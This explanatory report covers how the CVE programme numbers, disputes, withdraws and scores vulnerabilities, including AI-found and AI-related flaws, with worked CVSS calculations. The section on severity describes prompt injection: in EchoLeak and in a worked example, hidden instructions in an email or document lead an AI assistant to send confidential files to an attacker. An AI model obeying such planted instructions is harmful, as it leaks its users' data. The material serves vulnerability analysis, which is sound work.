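The programme's Researcher Working Group has tried to solve both problems with a procedure called "dibs". A CNA that intends to assign an identifier to a flaw announces it in a shared GitHub channel, and the other CNAs leave that flaw to it. The trial began privately, with CNAs with broad scopes, such as research organisations and bug bounty programmes. By November 2025 CNAs had used the procedure to coordinate more than ten cases, and the group planned to bring in more CNAs and make the discussions public.

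Ten or so cases are too few to show how well dibs would work for tens of thousands of vulnerabilities a year, but dibs only needs to cover urgent, public flaws that nobody has claimed. The Board expected the experiment to lead to changes in the rules. Version 4.2.0 has a new rule, 4.2.16.9, that CNAs should coordinate with one another before assigning identifiers to flaws that are already public, and this rule may well have come out of the experiment.

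Dibs prevents two CNAs from numbering the same flaw only when both recognise it as the same. This limit matters for AI because one CNA may think the fault is in a travel planner while another thinks it is in the model, and neither then has a reason to look for the other's announcement.

### Duplicate reports from AI tools

AI has made simultaneous discovery more common because many people can now run similar tools on the same code. At the CVE Program's forum in July 2026, participants complained of duplicate reports and said removing them had become a significant part of their work. Some described a tenfold rise in reports or waves of hundreds of issues. Ken Williams of the technology company Broadcom described organisations finding a vulnerability internally and then receiving a report of it from outsiders months later.

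These accounts come from people who chose to attend a forum about AI and vulnerabilities, and a few of them had noticed no meaningful change. The notes include no estimate of what share of reports are duplicates. Outside the forum, the CVE Board has also discussed duplicates among a growing number of low-quality reports, along with AI-assisted findings and students' coursework submissions.

Duplicates from AI tools can be hard to recognise. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported from two security conferences in August that models don't always find the same flaws in the same code. Two companies that scan one program may therefore have lists that only partly overlap, and somebody has to compare them item by item. GitHub's Madison Ficorilli said that inaccurate reports flooded maintainers in the first four months of 2026, and that most reports since then have been valid but the flawed ones are harder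 to spot.

A duplicate report doesn't have to become a duplicate CVE record. If five people report the same flaw to a supplier and it assigns one identifier, the public count is still right, though the extra reports take up the supplier's time. Duplicate records are more likely when the five people report to different CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). GitHub alone had published more than 7,000 identifiers in 2026 by early August, so there is less time to check each one against those from other CNAs.

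### Letting AI companies number what their models find

The CVE Program recently gave OpenAI and Anthropic temporary status as CNAs for vulnerabilities that their models discover in certain software, according to Cybersecurity Dive. This pilot may apply if Claude finds a memory error in a video player, but not if someone tricks Claude into leaking data, which is a flaw in the AI itself. The pilot involves flaws in AI only when a model finds one in AI software, such as a tool for building agents. OpenAI's existing role as a CNA for its own products is separate from the pilot.

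The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires participants to provide reproducible evidence and have a person validate each finding. Much of the rest is about avoiding collisions. Before assigning an identifier, the AI company has to find out who else might be responsible:

- If the product's supplier is a CNA, or the programme's list of partners names the supplier under another CNA, the AI company must not assign one.
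- If the product's security policy names a different CNA, the AI company must work with that CNA unless restrictive terms make this impossible.
- If the supplier isn't a CNA, the AI company must tell it that it can choose any CNA. The AI company can assign an identifier and publish the record after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so.

Participants must also check for duplicate or overlapping findings and consult the Root when it isn't clear whose case it is. The pilot lasts six months. After a formal review at the end, the programme may continue, change or stop it.

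The 72-hour wait gives a supplier time to act and should also prevent some duplicate records between AI companies. Suppose two companies find the same bug in an image library maintained by a volunteer. One writes to the volunteer on Monday and the other on Tuesday, and neither gets an answer. The first company publishes a record on Thursday, and the second should find it before its own wait ends on Friday.

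If both companies write on Monday, both waits end on Thursday and neither company has a published record to find. The pilot's requirements don't explain how one company would learn about another's unpublished finding. Participants must join the Researcher Working Group, the group behind dibs, and could claim their findings there, but that would tell a competitor which software they had just found a vulnerability in.

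Somebody still has to notice that two findings match. One company might describe a crash when a library opens a damaged file, while another describes memory corruption in a function that runs a moment earlier. Someone who knows the code could see that one repair fixes both. The volunteer who maintains the library is probably the best person to ask, but may already have hundreds of other reports to read.

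## What happens when an entry is challenged or withdrawn?

A CNA may refuse a researcher's request for an identifier, and a supplier may object to a record that is already public. In the invented online shop case, the chatbot software's supplier could blame the shop for setting it up badly and deny that the software has a vulnerability. CVE has different, easily confused names for the possible outcomes.

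| Result | What happened | What a reader finds |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A CNA decided not to assign an identifier | Nothing, unless the researcher describes the flaw elsewhere |
| REJECTED | A CNA gave up an identifier it never used, or withdrew a published record | The identifier, with a notice that the CNA rejected it |
| DISPUTED | Somebody contests a record that stays published | The whole record, with a tag and an explanation |

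Every CVE identifier is in one of three states: reserved, published or REJECTED. DISPUTED is only a tag on a published record. The tag can be temporary or indefinite, according to *CVE Records States and Tags*, an episode of the CVE programme's podcast, We Speak CVE.

Many rejections are routine. Under the CVE Program's rules, CNAs must reject any identifier they reserved but didn't use (4.5.3.5). They may also withdraw a published record, for example because they now think no vulnerability exists or have found a duplicate (4.5.3.6). They must then explain why.

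A CNA can republish a rejected record only if it had published the record before rejecting it, according to the CVE Program's instructions for Vulnogram, a tool for editing records.

When a CNA marks a record as disputed, it must add an explanation, and programme members must show the tag and the explanation wherever they display the record (4.5.3.10 and 4.5.3.11). Websites outside the programme that copy CVE data don't have to show either.

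### How a dispute moves up

The original dispute policy of the CVE Program (2022) sets out these steps:

1. The objector sends the CNA a written argument, preferably with evidence such as engineering findings or the product's security policy.
2. The CNA acknowledges it within three business days.
3. The CNA consults the people involved, applies the programme's rules and decides within another five business days. It can ask for more time, but if the extension exceeds 15 business days, the objector can go to the Root above the CNA.
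4. If the CNA agrees with the objection, it changes the record. If not, it tells the objector in writing. An objector who is unhappy with either result can go to the Root, which follows the same steps.
5. After the Root comes a Top-Level Root, such as MITRE, which oversees several Roots.
6. The Council of Roots, in which the Roots meet, can then choose to take the case. If it declines, the Top-Level Root's decision is final. If it takes the case, its own decision is final, and it must inform the CVE Board.

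The Board approved a new version of the policy on 2 July 2025. The CVE Program acknowledged in its newsletter, *CVE Announce* (2025), that many people had found the process opaque and compared it to a "black box". The new version streamlined the procedure and defined terms such as "adjudicator" and "escalation".

Under the 2022 policy, if an objection was valid but the CNA wouldn't change its record, a CNA of last resort, which handles cases that other CNAs don't, would add the DISPUTED tag and the reason once the appeals were over. The policy also allowed disputes when neither side could prove its view. A few records had the tag from the start, because the original source described a bug and people disagreed about whether it was a vulnerability.

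Suppose a research group published the CVE record for the chatbot leak and the supplier wants it withdrawn. The supplier would have a good case if its software checked permissions by default and the shop had switched the check off despite clear warnings. Rule 4.1.3.5 recommends that CNAs not count well-documented changes an authorised user makes to default settings as vulnerabilities. If the software came without the check, the supplier would probably lose. If nobody could establish how the shop had set up the software, the record would probably stay public with a DISPUTED tag.

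The supplier's denial wouldn't settle the matter by itself, because under the rules other CNAs are expected to agree with a supplier only when it decides that its product *has* a vulnerability (Rule 4.1.1).

### When a CNA refuses

A dispute can also begin before any record exists. If a flaw isn't public yet and the CNA whose scope fits it best decides that it isn't a vulnerability, the requester has to use the dispute procedure (4.2.1.3). If the CNA agrees that it is a vulnerability but doesn't want to assign an identifier, the requester can go directly to a CNA of last resort. A requester that is also a CNA with a suitable scope can assign the identifier itself.

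One refusal is unusually well documented because Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, described it in *a CVE dispute* on his blog, daniel.haxx.se. Curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet, has roughly 30 billion installations. As a CNA for its own software, the project has published 57 vulnerabilities, and it received its first dispute on 10 February 2026.

The dispute concerned how curl checks a website's certificate, the file that proves the site's identity. Some certificates cover every name that ends in, for example, ".example.com". Curl wrongly accepted such a certificate for an address with nothing before the dot. To exploit this, an attacker would have had to get curl to connect to such an address, which the internet's normal naming system doesn't allow, and run an impostor site there. Curl's developers fixed the bug on 8 December 2025, judged the danger "lower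 than LOW" and didn't assign an identifier.

The reporter took the case to MITRE. MITRE asked curl for its reasons in February, on 28 May and on 15 June, and each time Stenberg sent much the same answer with a link to the same public discussion. On 24 June MITRE agreed with curl that the bug was not a vulnerability, mainly because an attacker would already need privileged access to the victim's computer. The dispute lasted 134 days, whereas a decision under the 2022 deadlines would normally take eight business days.

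Part of Stenberg's argument was that every new CVE record makes security teams around the world check and update their software, so a project should avoid raising the alarm over a problem that will almost never occur. That is a sensible concern, but the CVE rules don't set a minimum severity. Under them, a CNA should assign an identifier whenever it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability that is or will be public. A bug that makes curl trust an impostor sounds like a vulnerability, even if it is very unlikely to matter.

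OpenAI sets a similar threshold with its policy of numbering only "important" vulnerabilities in its products. The curl decision suggests that a supplier's judgement about very small risks can be upheld on appeal, though MITRE based its decision on the attacker's need for access, not on the burden of another record.

In January 2026 the CVE Board discussed a dispute between two CNAs. One, a supplier, had decided that a reported problem wasn't a vulnerability. The other sided with the researcher and went to MITRE, which put the two CNAs in touch. The second CNA eventually published a record. The minutes don't name either organisation.

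The case also revealed confusion about deadlines. Many people expect an identifier within 72 hours of reporting a flaw, but the Board thought the 72 hours start only when somebody has decided that the flaw is a vulnerability. Members accepted that the wording was ambiguous, and the August 2026 rules haven't clarified it. For a flaw that is already public, rule 4.2.1.2 seems to give the Root 72 hours from learning of a refusal both to decide whether there is a vulnerability and to have another CNA assign an identifier.

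Board members also said that CNAs and Roots still coordinate disputes largely by e-mail, which makes it hard to follow a case or look up its history. That could explain why MITRE kept asking curl the same question. Some members wanted a shared system for tracking disputes.

### How often CVE withdraws records

Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE Board, counted rejected and disputed records in January 2026. He explains in runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026) that past changes to a CVE record are hard to look up, so he wrote a script to search the saved versions of the whole list. The years in the table come from the identifiers, such as CVE-2025, and the percentages are shares of all rejections.

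| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 31,103 | 38,912 | 40,480 |
| Rejected | 603 | 737 | 1,648 |
| Rejected without ever being published | 517 (86%) | 547 (74%) | 1,545 (94%) |
| Rejected after publication, without a dispute tag | 69 (11%) | 108 (15%) | 85 (5%) |
| Rejected after a dispute tag | 17 (3%) | 82 (11%) | 18 (1%) |
| Still disputed in January 2026 | 126 | 105 | 120 |

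CVE rarely withdraws published records. CNAs withdrew 103 published records with 2025 identifiers, about a quarter of one per cent. Many more identifiers were rejected before publication, but these include identifiers that a CNA reserved and never needed, so their number doesn't measure failed reports. Unpublished rejections nearly tripled between 2024 and 2025, while the total number of records grew by only 4%. Beardsley attributes such rejections mostly to internal housekeeping, such as a CNA discovering that a reserved identifier was for a duplicate or for something that wasn't a bug.

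Beardsley concludes that the disputed tag doesn't mean a record will be rejected. This agrees with a Council of Roots post that, in his summary, presents the tag as a sign that people disagree. The 2023 and 2025 figures support him. Of the records that either were still disputed or had been rejected after a dispute, CNAs had rejected 12% for 2023 and 13% for 2025, but 44% for 2024.

It isn't clear why 2024 was so different. One CNA withdrawing a large batch of records could have caused it. The extra year for settling disputes can't be the main reason, since the 2023 records had been around even longer.

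The audit is a good measure of what happened to public records, but it misses many disagreements. The curl certificate dispute wouldn't appear because that bug never had an identifier. A dispute that the CNA dismissed without adding a tag wouldn't appear either, and one that ended when the CNA corrected a version number might not. Some people never file a dispute at all. Beardsley suggests the procedure may be so laborious that only very annoyed people bother, although he also thinks most records may be fine.

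In MITRE's experience as a CNA of last resort, suppliers and others object more often after publication than before, sometimes because the supplier had no process for handling security reports or because messages went astray. Better contact beforehand might therefore prevent some disputes. A developer of Kamailio, an open-source telephone server, similarly wrote on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2025) that a direct message from the CNA would have helped to start a conversation.

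### Records that stay disputed

Curl became a CNA partly because of its experience with records filed by other people. In 2023, CVE-2020-19909 appeared for a bug in curl 7.65.2. If a user set an extremely long delay before retrying a download, the number could become too large for the memory set aside for it. The security company ThreatDown (2023) reported that an unknown party had submitted the record in a batch with backdated identifiers and high severity scores.

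Stenberg objected that this was an ordinary bug, not a security vulnerability. The record received a DISPUTED tag but stayed public. An attacker seems unlikely to gain from the bug, since its main effect was that curl might retry too soon.

Stenberg later tried to have a separate curl record rejected, and MITRE again preferred to mark it as disputed. He wrote on daniel.haxx.se that MITRE thought the flaw deserved an identifier and considered a disputed tag less confusing than a rejection the original reporter might appeal. He could communicate with MITRE only through Red Hat, curl's Root. In his view, the tag gives a baseless claim too much credit, and he compared it to calling the shape of the earth disputed because somebody says it is flat.

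Other CNAs use different criteria for rejecting entries. VulDB, a vulnerability database that also assigns identifiers, adds the objector's reasoning to the public entry if the objection is reasonable. If the entry is entirely wrong, VulDB revokes it and rejects the CVE record. Under that approach, CVE-2020-19909 might well have been rejected.

A permanent tag leaves readers to judge the dispute themselves, which they may be badly placed to do. In the same Openwall discussion, another participant complained that disputes have no nuance, often stay open forever and do damage that is hard to undo. The tag alone doesn't distinguish a harmless bug from a serious flaw that a supplier refuses to acknowledge, so a security team has to read the explanation each time. That is manageable for 120 records, as Beardsley points out, but the number could grow. JFrog's *Vulnerability or Not a Vulnerability?*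 (2026) describes how AI-generated reports are adding to rising tension between researchers and open-source maintainers.

The CVE Board has been trying to improve disputed records for years. A proposal to the CVE Program (2017) would have recorded who disputed an entry, when and why, with a reason as short as "crash only". It left open whether anyone could file a dispute or only Board members and CNAs. Today's rules let anyone object and require an explanation, but they don't require the record to name the objector. Readers may therefore not know whether the objection came from the supplier, which may have a conflict of interest, or from an independent expert.

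In October 2025 the CVE Board disagreed about what to do with permanently disputed records. Some participants suggested that a group with several perspectives should make a final decision. Others preferred to leave both views on the record so that each organisation could respond according to its own circumstances. The Board didn't settle the question, but it asked a working group to list all the open disputes for review.

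A panel that rules on disputes would probably help more with AI than with ordinary software. Many AI disputes will likely be about what the rules mean, such as whether rule 4.1.6 excludes a jailbreak that makes an agent leak data. The same question will come up again with other products, and a reasoned decision would help the next CNA in a way that a tag wouldn't. A panel would be less useful when the facts are missing. If the only evidence is in a company's own server logs and the company won't share them, the registry's most accurate option may be to keep both accounts.

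### Withdrawn flaws that AI summaries bring back

Even a clear rejection may not reach everyone who has copied the record. Open WebUI's *AI Summaries of Rejected CVEs* describes what happened to some rejected records about its chat interface for language models.

For example, BaseFortify, a vulnerability website, put a "Rejected" badge on its entry for CVE-2024-7959 and included the CNA's notice. But when Open WebUI last checked, on 30 October 2026, the page also had an AI-written summary of how an attacker could exploit the flaw to reach internal services and perhaps run commands. It still gave a severity score of 7.7 and ranked the flaw above about 97% of others for likelihood of exploitation.

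The other example was on Vulners, which labelled its description of a rejected record "AI enhanced". In that description, Vulners told organisations to upgrade to a patched version. According to Open WebUI, no patched version existed because there was nothing to fix. Vulners had also given the record a higher risk score than the CNA had given it before withdrawing it.

Open WebUI explains that the rejection appears as a sentence in the description, while the fields around it still list a score, an affected version and a type of weakness. A language model that summarises the entry will mostly describe a live vulnerability. This error differs from an ordinary hallucination because the summary matches most of the entry.

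The proposed fix is for the software to check the record's state, which CVE supplies as a separate field, before generating any text. If the record is rejected, the software should write nothing or describe only the withdrawal. Otherwise, other sites could cite its summary as evidence, and a withdrawn flaw would seem better supported over time. The Vulners text already cited other databases as corroboration.

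Open WebUI has an obvious interest in making old complaints about its product disappear, and two examples don't show how common the problem is. A rejection doesn't prove that a flaw never existed, because CNAs also reject duplicates and mistaken identifiers. But whoever was right about the original flaw, someone who reads in a summary that they should install an update needs to know that the CNA has withdrawn the record.

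A copy of a rejected record's contents is worth keeping. A company that spent a week responding to CVE-2024-7959 may want to know what the record contained before it was rejected, and Beardsley had to search through old versions of the CVE list to reconstruct such changes. An old score needs a clear date and a warning so that readers don't mistake it for current advice.

### When the evidence for an AI incident falls apart

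The AI Incident Database (AIID) records allegations, so a company's denial doesn't usually undermine a record. If an online shop insisted that a screenshot of a leak by its chatbot was fake, editors could keep the incident and describe the leak as alleged. But if newspapers retracted their stories about the leak after an expert showed that somebody had made the screenshot in an image editor, that would undermine the record.

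When the evidence for an entry is challenged, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to stop adding reports or revise the record to show the uncertainty. Their examples are a forged forensic report and a disputed finding that a video was a deepfake. Editors shouldn't keep a confident claim about AI just because an early source made it. If no evidence of the AI system's involvement remains, they may have to reclassify the record or remove it from the incident collection.

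The fake screenshot could end the incident registry's record of the 3 March leak. The researcher's note would still show that the chatbot software *could* leak an address, so editors could file it as an issue. The CVE record wouldn't need to change, because it depends on the flaw in the software and not on whether the leak happened.

AIID editors are supposed to correct errors openly and add a note if they change what an incident covers. When they merge duplicates, the old identifier redirects readers to the surviving record. Atherton and McGregor don't require a redirect or a public notice when editors remove an incident because the evidence no longer supports it. A researcher could discover the removal by comparing an old export of the database with a new one, but might not learn the reason. A short notice like CVE's would help anyone who had already cited the incident.

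The guide also doesn't give a named company a formal appeal process, with deadlines or a higher body to review the decision. Like anyone else, the company can submit its own account, and editors can attach it as a report. Atherton and McGregor caution that an institution's statement can be authoritative about what it did but self-protective about its responsibility.

The lack of an appeal procedure makes it harder for a company with a fair complaint to get a second opinion, but it also prevents a company with a large legal department from using appeals to wear down a small group of editors. Publishing the company's objection and the editors' answer with the record would be a modest improvement, even if nobody above the editors could change the result.

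AIID editors express doubt mainly through words such as "reportedly" and "allegedly" in the title and description, and sometimes in an editor's note. This is clear enough to someone reading one record, but it makes contested incidents hard to exclude when counting with software. AI summaries miss rejections written as sentences for much the same reason. A separate field for disputed evidence would solve this if editors used it consistently. They would probably have to reserve it for specific challenges, since almost every incident begins as an allegation.

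The four-day limit on collecting articles makes it harder for the OECD's monitor to correct its entries. A retraction published a month later might become a separate event and leave the original entry's summary unchanged.

The main risk for the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) may come from the records it takes from CVE. If a CVE Numbering Authority later rejects one, AVID's copy will be out of date until somebody notices.

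## Who decides how severe an AI failure is, and do they agree?

People who agree that a flaw exists can still disagree about how serious it is. In June 2025 Microsoft published a CVE record for EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software. An attacker could e-mail someone hidden instructions. According to a post reproduced on Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711*, the message could sit unread until the person asked Copilot a routine question and Copilot retrieved the message as background material. Copilot could then leak confidential information. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) records that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical). The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it at 7.5 (high).

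The CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) that publishes a CVE record can also score the flaw's severity, so suppliers that act as CNAs often rate flaws in their own products. Until April 2026, NIST aimed to add its own score to every record in the National Vulnerability Database. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, adds a different kind of assessment to some records. Readers who find all three have to decide which to use.

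### How CVSS turns ratings into a score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) has three groups of metrics. As FIRST, the association that maintains it, explains, the base metrics describe features of a vulnerability that stay the same over time and for every user. Temporal metrics cover things that change, such as whether a fix exists, and environmental metrics cover one organisation's circumstances. Most published scores use only the base metrics. Version 3.1, which is still in wide use, has eight:

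| Base metric | What the rater decides | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker has to get | Network, adjacent network, local, physical |
| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low, high |
| Privileges required | How much access the attacker needs beforehand | None, low, high |
| User interaction | Whether somebody else has to take part | None, required |
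| Scope | Whether the attack affects resources beyond the vulnerable component's own security boundary | Unchanged, changed |
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability (three metrics) | How much of each the victim loses | None, low, high |

Each rating has a fixed number, except Scope, which determines the formula. A score below 4.0 is low, 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, and 9.0 or above is critical.

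The eight ratings can combine in 2,592 ways, but there are only 101 possible scores, so very different flaws can get the same score. For example, a flaw that lets any stranger read all of a system's data gets 7.5, and so does one that only lets a stranger crash the system.

The CVSS formula reflects expert opinion. According to *Understanding CVSS v3.1*, the CVSS working group first agreed which severity levels different combinations of metric values deserved, then worked with the consultancy Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until the scores matched. The experts therefore judge a flaw that scores 8 to be worse than one that scores 4, but nobody has shown that it does twice as much damage.

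### One prompt injection, four scores

Suppose a company's AI assistant can read the files in its document store. An attacker without an account e-mails an employee a document with a hidden instruction to send confidential files to the attacker, and the assistant obeys. The assistant doesn't change any files, and everything keeps running.

Most of the ratings are easy. The attack works over a network, has low complexity and needs no privileges. The loss of confidentiality is high, and there is no loss of integrity or availability. User Interaction and Scope are harder to rate.

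A rater could choose "required" for user interaction if the employee has to ask the assistant to summarise the document. They would naturally choose "none" if the assistant reads incoming documents by itself, and might also choose it if the employee asks about something else and never knowingly uses the document.

For Scope, "unchanged" makes sense if the assistant and the document store belong to one product and share a single set of permissions that already let the assistant read the files. If the store is a separate service with its own access controls, "changed" is reasonable because a flaw in the assistant has exposed files that another system was protecting.

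The formulas in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* then give the score in four steps:

1. **Combine the losses.** A high loss counts as 0.56 and no loss as 0, so the result is 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0) = 0.56.
2. **Work out the impact.** If Scope is unchanged, this is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595. If it is changed, it is 7.52 × (0.56 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.56 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 3.993.
3. **Work out how easy the attack is.** Without user interaction, this is 8.22 × 0.85 (network) × 0.77 (low complexity) × 0.85 (no privileges) × 0.85 (no interaction) = 3.887. If a user must act, the last number is 0.62 and the result is 2.835.
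4. **Add the impact and ease of attack.** If Scope is changed, multiply the sum by 1.08. The maximum is 10, and the result always goes up to the next tenth.

| | A user must act | No user has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Scope unchanged | 3.595 + 2.835 = 6.430, so **6.5** (medium) | 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.482, so **7.5** (high) |
| Scope changed | 1.08 × (3.993 + 2.835) = 7.374, so **7.4** (high) | 1.08 × (3.993 + 3.887) = 8.510, so **8.6** (high) |

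All four scores are defensible for the same attack. If a company's policy is to fix high-severity flaws within a week and medium ones within a month, the choice of score could leave the assistant exposed for three more weeks.

Microsoft scored EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 and NIST scored it at 7.5, though both agreed that it needed no user interaction. NIST rated Scope as unchanged and found only a loss of confidentiality. Microsoft rated Scope as changed, which alone raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6. It also found a low loss of integrity, which accounts for the rest of the difference.

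### What each version changed

Version 2, from 2007, had six base metrics, none of which covered user interaction or Scope. Raters also measured the damage against the whole computer, so a leak of a program's most sensitive data might count as only a partial loss. Critics complained that the ratings were too coarse to distinguish very different flaws.

Version 3, from 2015, added the two missing metrics and had raters measure the damage to the affected component instead. Cobb (2015), writing for IBM, reports that the score for Heartbleed, a flaw that leaked secrets from the memory of many web servers, rose from 5.0 to 7.5, while the score for an Adobe Acrobat flaw fell from 9.3 to 7.8. Neither flaw had changed, so a chart of average severity over time needs to use one version throughout.

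CVSS version 3.1, from 2019, kept the same metrics and clarified the instructions. According to INCIBE's *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, one of the main clarifications was that CVSS measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. SecurityWeek reported that FIRST also introduced a standard way for industries such as healthcare to add their own metrics.

Version 4.0, from November 2023, made larger changes:

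- **Scope is gone.** According to Qualys' *Understanding CVSS v4 and everything you need to know* (2023), it was unclear and led suppliers to score inconsistently. Raters now record the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any other systems the attack reaches.
- **User interaction has three levels.** These are none, passive and active. Tenable's *CVSSv4 is coming* gives a routine login as an example of passive interaction and switching off a security feature as an example of active.
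- **Attack complexity is split in two.** A new metric, attack requirements, covers conditions that have to exist in the target system.
- **The temporal metrics are now "threat" metrics.** INCIBE's *CVSS V4.0* notes that raters no longer record whether a fix exists or how reliable the report is.
- **A lookup table replaces the formula.** Experts ranked 270 groups of similar rating combinations, and the calculator works out scores within each group.

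The new interaction levels suit AI assistants well, because asking Copilot an ordinary question seems to count as passive interaction. The replacement for Scope may help less, because raters still have to decide whether an assistant and the mailbox it reads are one system or two. They will at least record where they think the damage occurred.

### Do experienced raters agree?

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, tested how consistently 196 CVSS users, most of whom used it at work, rated flaws. Each person rated four of eight flaws under version 3.1, working from written descriptions. The researchers concentrated on the attack vector, user interaction and scope metrics, which experienced raters had said often caused arguments.

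The table shows some of the results. The last column gives Finn's coefficient, which is 1 when everyone agrees and close to 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

| Flaw and metric | How the raters split | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Google Chrome flaw: attack vector | 70% network, 30% local | 0.33 |
| Adobe Acrobat flaw: attack vector | 60% local, 40% network | 0.21 |
| Reflected cross-site scripting: user interaction | 76% required, 24% none | 0.25 |
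| Stored cross-site scripting: user interaction | 58% required, 42% none | 0.02 |
| Five flaws: Scope | About 60% unchanged, 40% changed | 0.04 to 0.08 |

In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker puts malicious code on a web page, and the code runs in the browser of anyone who visits. Similarly, an instruction hidden in a document can take effect when an AI assistant reads it. Raters were almost evenly divided on whether visiting the page counts as user interaction. FIRST counts it in its published examples. By the same reasoning, asking Copilot a question might count too, but neither Microsoft nor NIST counted it for EchoLeak.

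Scope was worse still. One participant wrote: "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses."

These splits suggest roughly how raters' scores might differ for the AI assistant in the worked example. If 60% of raters left Scope unchanged, 58% thought a user had to act, and the two choices were independent, about 35% would give a score of 6.5, 25% would give 7.5, 23% would give 7.4 and 17% would give 8.6. This is only an illustration, since none of the eight flaws involved AI.

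Participants also didn't always agree with their own earlier ratings. Nine months later, 59 of them rated two of the same flaws again, and 68% put at least one in a different severity band. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 27 moved to a higher band and 24 to a lower one. The nearly even split suggests that the raters were inconsistent rather than becoming stricter with experience.

Participants with more years of CVSS practice were not measurably more accurate. Those who consulted the official documents while rating did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them. Most participants still considered CVSS useful.

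The study probably overstates everyday disagreement in some ways. Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose metrics that cause trouble. Participants also worked alone from short descriptions, whereas 55% said colleagues always or often reviewed their scores at work. A disputed metric also doesn't always change the severity band. The Acrobat flaw scores 7.8 as a local attack and 8.8 as a network one, and both scores are in the high band.

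Earlier studies also report disagreement about CVSS. Wunder and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Holm and Afridi in which 384 people rated flaws under version 2, and 38% of their ratings fell in a different severity band from the NVD's. A 2020 study by Allodi and others left out the Scope metric because even the designers of CVSS were still arguing about it.

### When the supplier and the NVD differ

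*The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared CNA and NVD scores for 44,180 vulnerabilities under CVSS version 3.1, using data up to January 2025. For 194 of the 266 CNAs (73%), the median record differed from the NVD's in at least one of the eight ratings. VulDB's median record differed in three. Across all the CNAs, they and the NVD disagreed mainly about attack complexity, user interaction and the amount of damage.

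NIST also runs audits that compare its ratings with those in a CNA's 40 most recent submissions or updates. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation* (2025) gives the results for September 2025. Of 320 individual ratings, 262 (82%) matched, but all eight ratings matched for only five of the 40 vulnerabilities, and four of those five dated from 2019. The most common disagreement was over scope, which differed in 13 records. In 12 of those, Microsoft had rated scope as changed, while NIST's analysts found no clear sign that the attack crossed a security boundary.

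The audit includes EchoLeak and two other Copilot leaks, which Microsoft published in August 2025. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53774* (2025) and *CVE-2025-53787* (2025) give Microsoft's scores for those two, and NIST's scores come from entering its ratings into the formula.

| Vulnerability | Microsoft | NIST | Ratings that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32711 (EchoLeak) | 9.3 (critical) | 7.5 (high) | Scope, integrity |
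| CVE-2025-53774 | 6.5 (medium) | 7.5 (high) | Confidentiality, integrity |
| CVE-2025-53787 | 8.2 (high) | 7.5 (high) | Integrity |

Microsoft put the three flaws in three different severity bands, while NIST rated them identically. The two August records have the same one-line description and the same weakness type, so an outsider can hardly tell them apart. Microsoft may well have known that one leak was worse than the other, but NIST's analysts had only the public records.

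When two scores differ, readers therefore can't tell from the difference alone which is wrong. When Zhang and colleagues showed their results to NIST, several CNAs and the CVSS working group, the explanations ranged from simple mistakes to cases where the two sides were right to differ. The researchers also found that agreement has improved since 2025.

These differences can also affect programs trained to predict severity from a vulnerability's description. Zhang and colleagues found that the accuracy of such a program could fall by 40% when they trained it on one organisation's scores and tested it on another's, because it had partly learned the first organisation's way of scoring.

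### Severity and risk

A common criticism of CVSS is that companies use it to measure risk, though it covers only severity. Severity is how bad a vulnerability is in itself, while risk also depends on whether anyone is likely to attack, whether the vulnerable system is exposed and what the organisation would lose. Wunder and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Spring and others, who argued that companies often treat the base score as a risk rating and that nobody had justified the formula with evidence or theory. In 2021 Spring and others added that the score ignores context and danger to human life, for example when the flaw is in a medical device.

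FIRST replies that CVSS was never meant to measure risk, and that organisations should adjust the base score to their own situation. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* lists the labels FIRST introduced in that version to make this clearer. A score that uses only the base metrics is now "CVSS-B", and one that also includes threat and environmental metrics is "CVSS-BTE". According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the base score uses the worst case for anything the user hasn't filled in.

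The adjustments can be large. In the worked example, the leak scores 7.5 if Scope is unchanged and no user has to act. Version 3.1 also lets an organisation rate how much it depends on confidentiality. A women's refuge using the assistant might rate this high, which multiplies the 0.56 for lost confidentiality by 1.5 and raises the score to 9.3. A museum that stored only its published catalogues might rate it low, which halves the 0.56 and lowers the score to 5.7.

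Many people don't make these adjustments. Of the 196 users Wunder and colleagues surveyed, 59% used CVSS to decide what to fix first, but only 55% used the optional scores at work. FIRST is right about how CVSS should work, but its warning can't do much for people who have never read the instructions.

Readers can miss even a published adjustment. Microsoft's ratings for EchoLeak included temporal metrics, which recorded that working attack code was unproven and that an official fix existed. These metrics lower the score from 9.3 (critical) to 8.1 (high). But Lutra Security's page displays 9.3 and shows the temporal ratings only as abbreviations at the end of a line of code.

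Spring and others developed the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a decision tree that produces an action instead of a number. In CISA's version, an organisation considers whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much control it would give them, and how far essential services and public wellbeing depend on the system. The answers lead to one of four decisions, from tracking the flaw to acting on it immediately.

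CISA publishes its answers to the first three questions. GCVE (2025) lists them for EchoLeak: no known exploitation, an attack that could be automated, and a "total" technical impact. However, the change log in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that the impact was rated "partial" three days earlier. A decision tree makes the reasoning easier to follow, but people still judge each answer.

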